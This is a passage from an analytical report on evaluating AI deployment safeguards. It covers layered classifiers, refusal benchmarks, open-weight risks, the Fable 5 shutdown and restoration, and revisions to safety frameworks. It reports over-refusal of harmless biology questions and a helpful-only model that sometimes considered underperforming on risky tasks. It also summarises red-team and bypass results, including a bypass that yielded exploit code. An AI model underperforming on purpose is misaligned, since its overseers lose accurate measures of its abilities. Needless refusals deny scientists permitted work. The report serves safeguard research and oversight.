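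**Filters.** On ExploitBench, Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 steps. This is the largest measured effect of any single part of a deployment. Nobody in this test was trying to evade the safeguards, so the result is evidence of how they handle plain requests, not of how well they resist evasion.

**User checks, monitoring and cloud platform.** A benchmark that sends separate requests will usually give the same score whether or not the company vets its users and reviews their activity, because these protections work on people over time. Anthropic, for example, requires that it be able to keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, on its own and third-party services, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. If a cloud company could opt out, a deployment there would have the same refusal rate but weaker protection. An evaluation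 of each deployment therefore has to cover these protections separately, or the scores won't show differences between platforms.

### When anyone can run the weights

Publishing a model's weights removes most of these parts from the developer's control. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls safeguards such as monitoring, revoking access and screening outputs unenforceable once the weights are public, because they depend on the developer controlling the deployment. Only safeguards built into the weights remain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls one such approach capability limitation, which means changing the training or the weights so that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

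Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November 2026. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to preserve general coding ability. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

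The comparison is a good test of whether the measures had an effect, because it holds most other things constant. The model failed twice as often with the measures (19% against 9.5%), but it still succeeded at about four in five tasks and did better than its predecessor. The result therefore supports the claim that Moonshot made the model less capable, but gives little support to the claim that it is safe. Moonshot's stated aim was the narrower one of not publishing weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability.

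The 81% also applies only to the model as Moonshot tested it. Outsiders can train an open-weight model further, connect it to other tools or run it with more computing power, and each change creates a configuration that Moonshot never tested. Filters on Moonshot's website protect only against misuse by that website's users. The most relevant deployment of an open-weight model is therefore a modified copy used by a capable outsider, and an evaluator has to approximate it by modifying the model before release.

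Evaluators also have less time to test a model before its weights are released. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its own services on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Two government institutes, the UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model before the planned release and found it significantly weaker than the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A worrying result could have changed the plan during those 11 days but not after the weights were published, which is why AISI, as quoted by The Decoder, calls the risk from open models' cyber abilities persistent and irreversible.

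### Testing with the safeguards on and off

A company that tests only the product it sells can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or the filters are hiding it. Testing only the model without safeguards doesn't show how exposed the public is. Anthropic chose between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for each test and states in the system card which one it used.

| What evaluators test | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
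|---|---|---|
| The model without safeguards | Which protections the model needs, and what a thief or a vetted user could do with it | What the public can get |
| The deployed system, with plain requests | What ordinary users get, including how often it blocks harmless work | Whether the safeguards withstand an attack |
| The deployed system, under attack | How much effort a bypass takes | What the model could do if the attack succeeded completely |

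One of Anthropic's biology exercises illustrates the first row. Six PhD biologists each worked with a language model specialist for 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

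Six teams are too few to measure the size of the effect, and no team worked without AI. Anthropic still treats the exercise as its strongest single sign that the model might substitute for world-leading specialists, the ability that defines its CB-2 threshold. The result is a reason for strong filters in the public deployment of Fable 5, but it is weak evidence of what the public gets there, since Opus 4.8 handles most biology requests. Scientists in the planned biology programme would get something much closer to what the exercise tested, so the result is a fairly direct estimate of the risk from that deployment.

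Evaluators need to specify what configuration they mean by "without safeguards." Anthropic ran the rice exercise on the final Mythos 5, but it used an earlier "helpful-only" version, without the usual harmlessness safeguards, for expert red-teaming, uplift trials and automated tests on known weapons. It expected this version to be about as capable as the final Mythos 5 but did not compare them directly. The helpful-only version also sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on risky biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions, but both problems matter most when a test score is low, because either could make the model look less capable than it is.

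When a deployed model with safeguards fails at a harmful task, the safeguards may have stopped it, or the task may have been too hard. To help distinguish the two, Anthropic chose cyber tasks that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. An automated attacker then had up to 400 turns to get each model to do a task. It succeeded on 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, but 5% with Fable 5. Fable 5 is based on a stronger model, so a lack of ability can't explain the lower success rate.

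Even a well-designed safeguard test may cover a different deployment from the one readers have in mind. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic reported that a bug bounty (a competition that pays people for finding weaknesses) had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, those hours came from a public competition on Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Participants made about 100,000 attempts, with two narrow successes. A private competition on Fable 5 itself had 2,000 attempts and no successes.

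The two systems used the same classifier, but Anthropic had to train their probes, small detectors that read a model's internal signals, separately for each model. The public result is therefore good evidence about the classifier and weaker evidence about Fable 5. It is weaker still for API customers, because participants couldn't use the API and so couldn't fully automate their attacks.

### The full set of safeguards

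GovAI wants evaluators to look beyond refusals to the whole safeguard stack, meaning all the layers of protection around a deployment. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this layered approach defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage. Anthropic's protections against known chemical and biological weapons, for example, include classifiers, control over who gets exemptions from them, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid responses to new jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights.

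Each layer needs its own kind of evidence. The table gives plausible tests, most of which have no shared benchmark yet.

| Layer | A test that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Training that limits knowledge or teaches refusal | Capability and refusal tests on the model alone |
| Classifiers | Plain requests and attacks on the live service |
| User checks | Trial applications from people who shouldn't qualify |
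| Monitoring | Planted misuse, with a record of whether and when staff notice it |
| Response to new attacks | Time from the first report to a working fix |
| Security of the weights | Attempted break-ins by hired security specialists |

Evaluators can't work out how many harmful attempts will get past all of a deployment's layers from separate figures for each layer, because the result also depends on whether the same attempts defeat every layer. Suppose three layers each stop 90% of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, 0.1% of attempts get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same attempts defeat every layer, 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

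Real systems probably fall in between. Reliability engineers often split failures into those with a common cause, which defeat every layer at once, and those that happen independently. The table applies that method to the same three layers.

| Share of each layer's failures with a common cause | Harmful attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% |

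If only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, about eleven times as many attempts get through as the simple multiplication predicts. For example, a company might train its refusals and its filter on the same list of dangerous topics, so that both miss whatever the list omits. On BioTIER, many models from different companies were weak on the same 12 prompts. Failures can also overlap less than chance would predict if the developer designs one layer to cover another's gaps, and then fewer than 0.1% of attempts would get through.

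The arrangement of the layers also affects how much harmful traffic they stop. For cyber misuse in Fable 5, a probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger classifier, whose verdict is combined with the probe's to make the final decision. This saves computing power and can reduce false alarms, but the classifier can't catch anything the probe misses. If the probe caught 90% of harmful traffic and the classifier confirmed 90% of that, together they would stop 81% and miss 19%, which is worse than either alone. An evaluator who multiplied the two miss rates would wrongly conclude that the pair misses only 1%.

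The solution is to test the layers together, or at least test each later layer on the attempts that got past the earlier ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts get past the filter, and monitoring catches 40 of them. Its catch rate in this deployment is then 40%, even if it catches 90% of misuse in general. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes early work in this direction, in which developers estimate the remaining risk based on the individual controls, how well they work together, and the security of the surrounding infrastructure.

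Testing a whole stack of safeguards takes many more attempts than testing one layer, which helps explain why evaluators might prefer to multiply the layers' separate failure rates. To be 95% confident that one layer stops at least 90% of attempts, an evaluator needs to see 29 attempts in a row fail. To be equally confident that the whole stack lets through no more than 0.1%, the evaluator needs to see about 3,000 in a row fail. Both figures assume that the test attempts resemble those of real attackers, which is harder to guarantee than the number of attempts.

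### Safeguard levels for different attackers

GovAI's proposed "safeguard levels" would combine the results for all the layers into a rating against different threat actors (the kinds of people or groups who might cause harm).

Anthropic's assessment of its own model illustrates why an evaluation should name the attacker. Anthropic considers the risk of catastrophe from known weapons low but not negligible with its protections in place, and it defines that threat in terms of people with basic technical backgrounds. It thinks a highly sophisticated state actor that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's biological capabilities without any safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. In the calculation above, theft is a common cause of failure because a stolen copy runs without any of the deployment layers, including the classifiers, the user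 checks and the monitoring.

Averaging the scores of the safeguard layers would be a poor way to set a deployment's safeguard level. A deployment with excellent filters and weak security might get a middling score, although it could be well protected against an amateur and almost unprotected against a state. A better rule would be to list the routes open to each kind of attacker, estimate how well the layers on each route work together, and base the level for that attacker on the least protected route.

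Some companies already use a different kind of graded level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes three "deployment mitigation levels" from G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. Level 1 includes measures such as publishing model cards. Level 2 adds real-time filtering of requests and answers, regular robustness tests and a gradual rollout. Level 3 includes detection of unusual activity and encrypted handling of data, and repeats Level 2's wording on gradual rollout.

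These levels describe which measures a company has adopted. Two companies could both reach Level 2 with filters of very different quality, and readers could not tell from the label which attackers either company's filters can stop. Lists of measures are easier to verify, though, because a composite level in GovAI's sense would need evidence about user checks and monitoring that hardly anyone publishes in comparable form. An early version of the composite level might have to give a level for some attackers and "not assessed" for others.

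### Are there too many configurations to test?

The obvious objection to Recommendation 3 is that there are too many configurations to test. A model with three reasoning settings, four sets of tools, three system prompts, three filter settings and four cloud platforms has 432 possible configurations. Business customers add many more by writing their own system prompts and connecting their own software. No company could fully evaluate each one, and a standard that required it would probably produce hundreds of superficial tests.

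GovAI asks only about major deployments, which removes most of the 432. Grouping reduces the number further, because deployments need separate tests only where they differ in a part that matters for the claim. Fable 5 can be grouped with the planned biology programme for cyber misuse, since both keep the cyber safeguards, and with the Glasswing version for biological misuse. Testing all three products separately in both fields would take six tests. Grouping cuts that to four, plus a check on whether flagged requests are blocked or go to Opus 4.8.

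Evaluators can group deployments wrongly, though. An evaluator who grouped Fable 5's API with its chat product because they share weights and classifiers would have missed a twofold difference in harmful responses. A cheap automated test on a few members of each group would catch a difference that large. Evaluators can also test a sample of the products that customers might build themselves. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty could write their own system prompts and add tools, so it covered many setups that Anthropic hadn't thought of.

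Companies can also start by testing the most capable configuration with the fewest restrictions. If even that version can't give serious help, they don't need to test the more restricted ones. Anthropic made a similar inference between models when it classified Opus 4.8 largely based on tests of Mythos Preview. But starting with the least restricted version saves work only if the result is reassuring. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers, so testing that version can't clear the more restricted deployments, and each one needs evidence that its own safeguards are sufficient.

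The worst case can also be hard to identify. Maximum effort wasn't Fable 5's best setting on Vending-Bench, and extra data made several models worse at predicting whether a virus would assemble. Evaluators would do better to try several strong configurations on a small set of tasks, then run the full test on the best of them.

Some types of test take more effort than others, so a company may not need to run every test on every deployment. Uplift studies and expert red-teaming are slow, so a company could run them once, on a capable version of the model without safeguards. Automated refusal tests take little enough effort to repeat for every major deployment. Testing safeguards by attacking them takes a moderate amount of effort, and a company could concentrate these attacks on the deployments with the most users or the most dangerous permitted uses.

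When a company changes a deployment, it can limit retesting to what the change affects. A new filter calls for new tests of refusals, false positives and robustness, but the capability results for the underlying model still hold. A new biological tool calls for retesting both capabilities and the filter, because it could add capabilities and produce requests that the filter doesn't recognise. To retest selectively, the company needs a record of which results depend on which parts. It also needs to do some testing of the whole system, because parts that work alone can fail together.

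Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, would be a fair test of this approach. Anthropic designed its cyber safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as before, but now lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, so earlier results for those requests no longer apply. Because the new model is also more capable at cyber tasks, Anthropic gave its safeguards a wider safety margin. Evaluators would therefore need to repeat at least some of the older robustness tests for the remaining topics.

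## Reassessing safeguards after release

A test of a deployed model describes that deployment on the day of the test, and GovAI's next two recommendations cover what happens afterwards. Recommendation 4 is that developers specify how their safeguards must strengthen as biological uplift rises within a single capability tier. Recommendation 5 is that they report how they reassess and update safeguards when new findings emerge. A company can plan for rising uplift because its next model will probably be more capable than its last, but it needs a procedure for new findings because it can't predict them.

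### Stronger protection within one tier

OpenAI's models have kept getting more capable within its High tier, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release with OpenAI's biological filters off, the model set records on some of SecureBio's biology tests. Refusal rates didn't rise with capability. On BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the dangerous prompts and GPT-5.4 refused 73.3%. GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% in May 2026 and 52.3% in July, and SecureBio measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 66% after its limited release.

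These figures don't prove that OpenAI's protection got weaker overall. OpenAI may have strengthened its account checks or monitoring, which BioTIER doesn't measure, or decided that some of the questions are safe to answer. Under Recommendation 4, OpenAI would have stated in advance which safeguards had to get stronger as its models improved, and outsiders could have checked whether they did.

To estimate roughly how much stronger safeguards might need to be, suppose the expected harm from a deployment is the number of people who try to misuse the model, times the chance that each gets past the safeguards, times the harm the model's help adds when one does. If a new model doubles the added harm and nothing else changes, the company has to halve the chance of a bypass, say from 2% to 1%, to keep the expected harm the same. Even that may not be enough, because a more helpful model could attract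 more people who want to misuse it.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely for biological weapons, so a usable rule would probably work in steps. For example, a company could promise that once a model beats the median expert on a named laboratory test, its filters will withstand twice as many hours of expert attack. Using a benchmark score as a stand-in for uplift is a real weakness, but uplift studies take too long to set the requirement for every new model.

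Anthropic already does something similar, though without a published rule. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic's classifiers block anyway. The company made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. But a company that sets the margin at launch decides how much protection is enough when it already has a finished product to sell, and a rule set beforehand would be harder to bend.

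### Four ways for a result to go out of date

An evaluation can stop being valid when the model, the safeguards, or the standard changes, or when attackers learn something new, and each of these affects different results.

| What changes | An example from 2026 | What goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The model | OpenAI puts a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT | Capability results, and most safeguard results |
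| The safeguards | Anthropic retrains Fable 5's biology filter | Refusal rates, false positives and robustness |
| Attackers' knowledge | Researchers find a new way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards | Robustness, but not refusals of plain requests |
| The standard | Anthropic rewrites its CB-2 threshold | The conclusion, but none of the measurements |

Several parts of a safeguard can change at once. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut Fable 5's handovers of biology questions to a weaker model by about 85%. By then, blocked questions went to Claude Opus 5 instead of Claude Opus 4.8. Because a newer model now answers the blocked questions, they need retesting as well as the newly allowed ones.

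Anthropic published a figure for the reduction in handovers, but said only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on dangerous requests. Recommendation 5 would be most useful in this situation. The company had good reason to loosen a filter that was blocking questions about lab results and symptoms, but readers need the error rates for both harmless and dangerous requests to judge whether the new filter is better or just more permissive.

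### What changed between two runs of BioTIER

Marshall and colleagues ran BioTIER a second time on four models on 2 July 2026, with the same prompts and grading as in May.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May | Dangerous prompts refused, July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 |
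| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from last among the four models to second. A buyer who chose Grok over Gemini in May because Grok refused more dangerous questions would have been relying on an outdated ranking by July.

Random variation can't explain these changes. Each run produced 3,980 responses to the dangerous prompts, so the standard error of the change due to chance differences between runs is at most 1.1 points. Even Grok's drop is more than ten times that. The changes also spanned many themes and mostly went in the same direction within each model, which counts against a company having patched a single topic.

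In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from the API, but in July almost all of them did. In those cases, Google's system blocked the request and reported a refusal instead of letting the model write one. The extra protection therefore seems to come from Google's service, so another platform that offered the same model without this filter might not have it.

The filter also makes the model's own behaviour harder to see. Gemini itself refused 45.5% of the dangerous prompts in May, but in July the filter usually intervened, so the test no longer shows what the model would have done. If Google had relaxed the model's training at the same time, the July score wouldn't show it, but an attacker who got past the filter would benefit.

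All four models' scores on harmless prompts stayed within about two points. Marshall and colleagues see Gemini's improvement as evidence that a model can become safer without becoming less useful, which is fair for plain questions. But BioTIER is less informative about what users gained when GPT-5.5 and Grok became more permissive. Most models already answer nearly all the harmless prompts, so a looser filter can't raise that score much.

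Tests on two dates can't show why the scores changed or whether the change was lasting. OpenAI might have loosened a filter on purpose, changed the model without changing its name, or had a fault in its filters on 2 July. The three small models that grade the answers could also have changed. That is unlikely to be the main cause, because Opus 4.8's score held steady under the same graders and the other scores moved in opposite directions. SecureBio's summary slightly overstates the evidence by describing scores as changing from one day to the next, since the published runs were weeks apart.

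More frequent testing would help show when a shift happened, and it needn't be expensive. With one pass through the 398 dangerous prompts instead of ten, the difference between two dates would have a standard error of at most 3.5 points, which is precise enough to detect any of the three large shifts. One pass a week for a year would take about 20,700 requests, roughly as many as five full runs. To learn the cause of a shift, evaluators would still need the company's record of what it changed and when.

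### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company a private letter. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the letter required Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

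Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government reportedly gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to SecureBio. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued as it withdrew the models, Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that recalling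 models for such findings would halt new releases across the industry.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. If this comparison is right, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers, who could have switched to a weaker model. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, and the public can't weigh its account against the government's. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order.

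The government lifted the restrictions in stages, first letting a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique Amazon reported, but also flags more harmless coding requests. Government researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. SecureBio reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

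### What a prearranged process would have changed

According to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), a US executive order had set up voluntary government vetting for up to 30 days before a model's release, but officials hadn't fully developed the framework. Even a finished framework would not have covered the government's concern about Fable 5, which arose after the model's release. An advance agreement would also have needed to specify who assesses a new bypass, how serious it must be to justify a given response, and what test would end any resulting restriction.

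Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a way to grade how serious a safeguard bypass is. The draft covers cybersecurity and rates each bypass from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the bypass takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of its other scores. Assessors may raise the calculated rating if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it.

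By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably get a 0 or close to it, because weaker models could do the same things. That score would favor Anthropic, which published the draft after the dispute, so it would be more convincing if CAISI or another outside body judged how much a bypass adds. Checking whether other models can do the same things is quick, at least in a simple case. By the time Anthropic announced the shutdown, it had found that other public models could discover the vulnerabilities. If government evaluators had made the same comparison before sending the letter, they would have had either less reason to send it or evidence to show Anthropic.

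A process could also have offered a response between doing nothing and withdrawing the models. For example, Anthropic might have sent more cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 while it built a precise fix. Instead, the government chose a condition based on nationality, which Anthropic couldn't apply selectively. A rehearsal would probably have exposed that problem. But preparation wouldn't have removed all the delay, because developing and checking the new classifier took time, and Anthropic and the government might still have disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was.

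Another weakness of the draft is that it measures a bypass against the tools available at the time, so a rating can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but today it would score 0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for known software flaws, which defenders can fix, but the same rule could be dangerous in biology. If one freely available model gave serious help with a weapon, the scores for bypasses of every other company's safeguards could drop to 0 just as the overall danger increased.

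A quick comparison would also be harder in biology. An evaluator can run exploit code to see whether it works, but specialists would have to judge whether a biological answer removes a real obstacle, perhaps with only days to decide. SecureBio reasonably concludes that evaluators and officials need to set up their procedures before they get an alarming biological result.

After the shutdown, Anthropic promised to investigate significant bypasses quickly, notify the government, and share its new safeguards for independent testing. This is close to Recommendation 5, though for a different kind of risk. It would be easier to hold Anthropic to the promise if it specified a number of days instead of "quickly".

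### When companies rewrite their own standards

Companies judge their safeguards against their own safety frameworks, which they can also revise, so a deployment may pass a review it would have failed under the previous version. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often companies tell readers about such revisions. The study collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version, and the study traced 710 commitments through the resulting twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

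For each commitment in the older version, Zhu recorded whether the newer one kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it, and then looked for additions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what the commitment covers, what triggers it or how strongly it binds the company. Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about each material change. Eight of the twelve revisions came with such an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes.

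| What readers could learn from the company's account | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the commitment, or its general class, changed and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| That the commitment or its class changed, but not how | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's main figure, that 64% of the changes were silent, combines the last two rows. The 30% figure is safer. One author designed the study, Anthropic's Claude models helped code the changes, and no other person coded them independently. When other Claude models repeated part of the coding, most disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partly announced.

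Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. If we also count the 173 new commitments, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes, so the study doesn't show that frameworks became weaker overall. The stronger evidence of a problem is that companies disclosed weakenings less often than strengthenings. By the strict measure, they didn't disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer that companies hid weakenings on purpose, since the people who write the announcements may be more interested in what they have added.

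Some of the changes affect how a company would judge a model. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI research partly as doubling the pace of progress from 2020–2024 rates. The next version of its framework refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. Google DeepMind described the capability levels as "sharpened" when it announced that version, but without a number or a fixed starting period, it is harder for an outsider to say that a model has crossed the threshold.

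Longer announcements did little to solve the problem. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to leave fewer unmentioned, although eight revisions are too few to establish this firmly. A redline marks every edit to the old text. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for its largest, which made 86 material changes. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. Judging a deployment under both the old and new versions would also help readers of a safeguard review see whether the deployment passed because protection had improved or because the requirement had changed.

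### Fixed schedules and event triggers

A company can retest its safeguards on fixed dates or in response to specific events. The law already applies both approaches to companies' frameworks. According to Zhu, signatories to the European Union's code of practice must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. California gives large developers 30 days after materially modifying a framework to publish the new text with a justification. Recommendation 5 would apply similar practices to the safeguards.

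Testing on fixed dates catches changes that nobody reports. Marshall and colleagues found the shifts in GPT-5.5 and Grok by repeating a test, without a particular event prompting them to. Outsiders can also easily check whether a company kept to its schedule. But if changes happen at random times, a quarterly test will find them about six weeks late on average, and a weekly test three or four days late. A new bypass can spread long before a quarterly test would catch it.

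Event triggers are quicker and can direct retesting to the results in doubt. The table lists what a company might retest after different events.

| Event | What to retest | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| A new bypass | The affected safeguard, including on other dangerous topics | Capability results |
| A new biological design tool | What the model can do with the tool, and whether filters recognise the requests | Results for deployments without the tool |
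| A new access tier | The vetting and monitoring of its users, and the relaxed filters | Results for the public deployment |
| A new uplift result | Whether the existing protection is still enough | Measurements of refusals and robustness |

The triggers need limits, or every minor update would set one off. For tools, the Frontier Model Forum's brief focuses on those that contribute materially to biological design, engineering or experimental planning, and sets aside many used for classification or quality control. A standard could require a retest for the first group and only a note in the company's records for the second.

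Triggers for reassessment should also cover changes that don't affect how a model answers. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic allowed eligible customers to use the model without data retention until a new monitoring system is ready. The company had earlier defended its 30-day retention rule as a way to investigate bypasses, so the exemption calls for a new test of its monitoring.

The main weakness of triggers is that someone has to decide whether the event happened. A company may not notice a bypass, or it may notice and call it minor. Tests on a fixed schedule are therefore a good backstop. A sensible combination would be automated refusal tests every week, attacks on the safeguards after any relevant event and at least a few times a year, and a new uplift study when capabilities have risen enough to put the old one in doubt. Each published result could carry an expiry date, so that a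 company that skips a test can't keep citing its last result.

### Cost, stability and responsibility

Even with these limits, frequent retesting could be expensive, because expert attacks and uplift studies cost much more than automated tests. Anthropic says that it and outside groups spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release. Retesting only what an event affects would save much of this work, but a small developer might still struggle to afford the rest. A standard could require less expert testing for less dangerous models, though that wouldn't help a small developer with a very capable model.

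Customers may also object that constant updates make products unreliable. If a software company builds on Fable 5, a coding request that worked in early June could fail in July because of the new classifier. This is a real problem, but safeguards already change without a common standard, as the BioTIER re-runs show. Companies could number each version of their safeguards and tell customers what changed. But they shouldn't let customers stay on an old version for long, because a bypass that attackers already know would keep working there. They would also have to release urgent fixes before explaining them.

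The objection about accountability is harder to answer. When outsiders repeatedly test safeguards and officials negotiate the fixes, it becomes less clear who is responsible if the safeguards fail. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his team had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. If someone later used the model to cause serious harm, Anthropic could cite that approval, and the government could cite Anthropic's pledge to address the risks.

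A written record would reduce this problem. It would state which version of the safeguards was in use, who tested it, what they found, and who decided to keep the model available. Evaluators would then answer for the quality of their tests, and the company would answer for its decision to release. If a government could block a release, it would have to answer for how it used that power. Anthropic wants the government to have this power under a transparent process set out in law. Until such a law exists, Recommendation 5 can make a company's decisions easier to trace, but it can't settle how much responsibility an official takes on by approving a model.

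## Keeping access open for legitimate science

Strong safeguards can make a model less useful to scientists who study dangerous pathogens to protect people from them. GovAI's last two recommendations address this problem. Recommendation 6 is that developers introduce trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable. Recommendation 7 is that developers add compensating oversight if these programmes relax the restrictions on a model. That oversight could include supervision by the researcher's institution, records of how members use the model, or a quick way to suspend an account.

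### Why wording often can't settle whether a request is legitimate

Whether a use is legitimate depends on its purpose, the user and the setting they work in. The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* give a workable definition by limiting members to "legitimate, beneficial, and institutionally authorized" biology research that they described in their application. OpenAI's examples range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. Little of this shows up in the text of a request, so a filter screening a question about growing a virus can't check the laboratory's permits or who supervises the scientist.

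Anthropic gives two examples of harmless work that looks dangerous and involves questions that someone with worse intentions could also ask. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Real cases are no easier to judge. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of biological research that it considered potentially dangerous, and it banned the accounts. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, one user wanted help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous but could also contribute to vaccines. Anthropic was particularly concerned because the application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was linked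 to a military research institute. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic called that work clearly dual-use, since it could also help scientists recognise dangerous natural strains.

Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Anthropic didn't name the scientists or institutions because exposure could jeopardise legitimate research. If so, some of the bans may have stopped legitimate research too, and outsiders can't tell how many did. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that users rarely ask outright for a biological weapon. A filter that looked only for open malice would therefore miss most of what worries the company, but filtering for dangerous subjects will block scientists.

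### How often models refuse harmless biology

Most of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested on BioTIER answered more than 98% of its 144 harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%, refusing about 34 and 31 prompts respectively. Anthropic's other heavily protected models answered between 86.3% and 89.4%. A few models from other companies, including OpenAI's o3, answered between 95.3% and 97.8%.

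The refusals by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 clustered in themes bordering on dangerous topics. SecureBio sees them as misjudgments of borderline questions, not a general refusal to discuss biology. They would affect a biosafety officer, whose ordinary questions are mostly about such subjects, more than a student asking about cell division. Because BioTIER deliberately includes many of these subjects, its percentages probably overstate how often an average user would be refused.

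A high score on these prompts is also weak evidence of how well a model serves professional scientists. BioTIER scores models as public products, so it counts a refusal of any of its 149 dual-use prompts as correct, even though verified scientists should get answers to them. A model could refuse every dual-use question from a verified virologist and still have a false-positive rate of zero.

### Whether safer models have to be less useful

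On BioTIER, the models that refused the most dangerous prompts also refused the most harmless ones. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and test date | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, May | 45.5% | About 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, July | 73.5% | Within about 2 points of May |
| Grok 4.20, May | 80.2% | 95.3–97.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | 94.9% | 86.3–89.4% |
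| Claude Opus 4.7, first run | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, first run | 96.4% | 76.3% |

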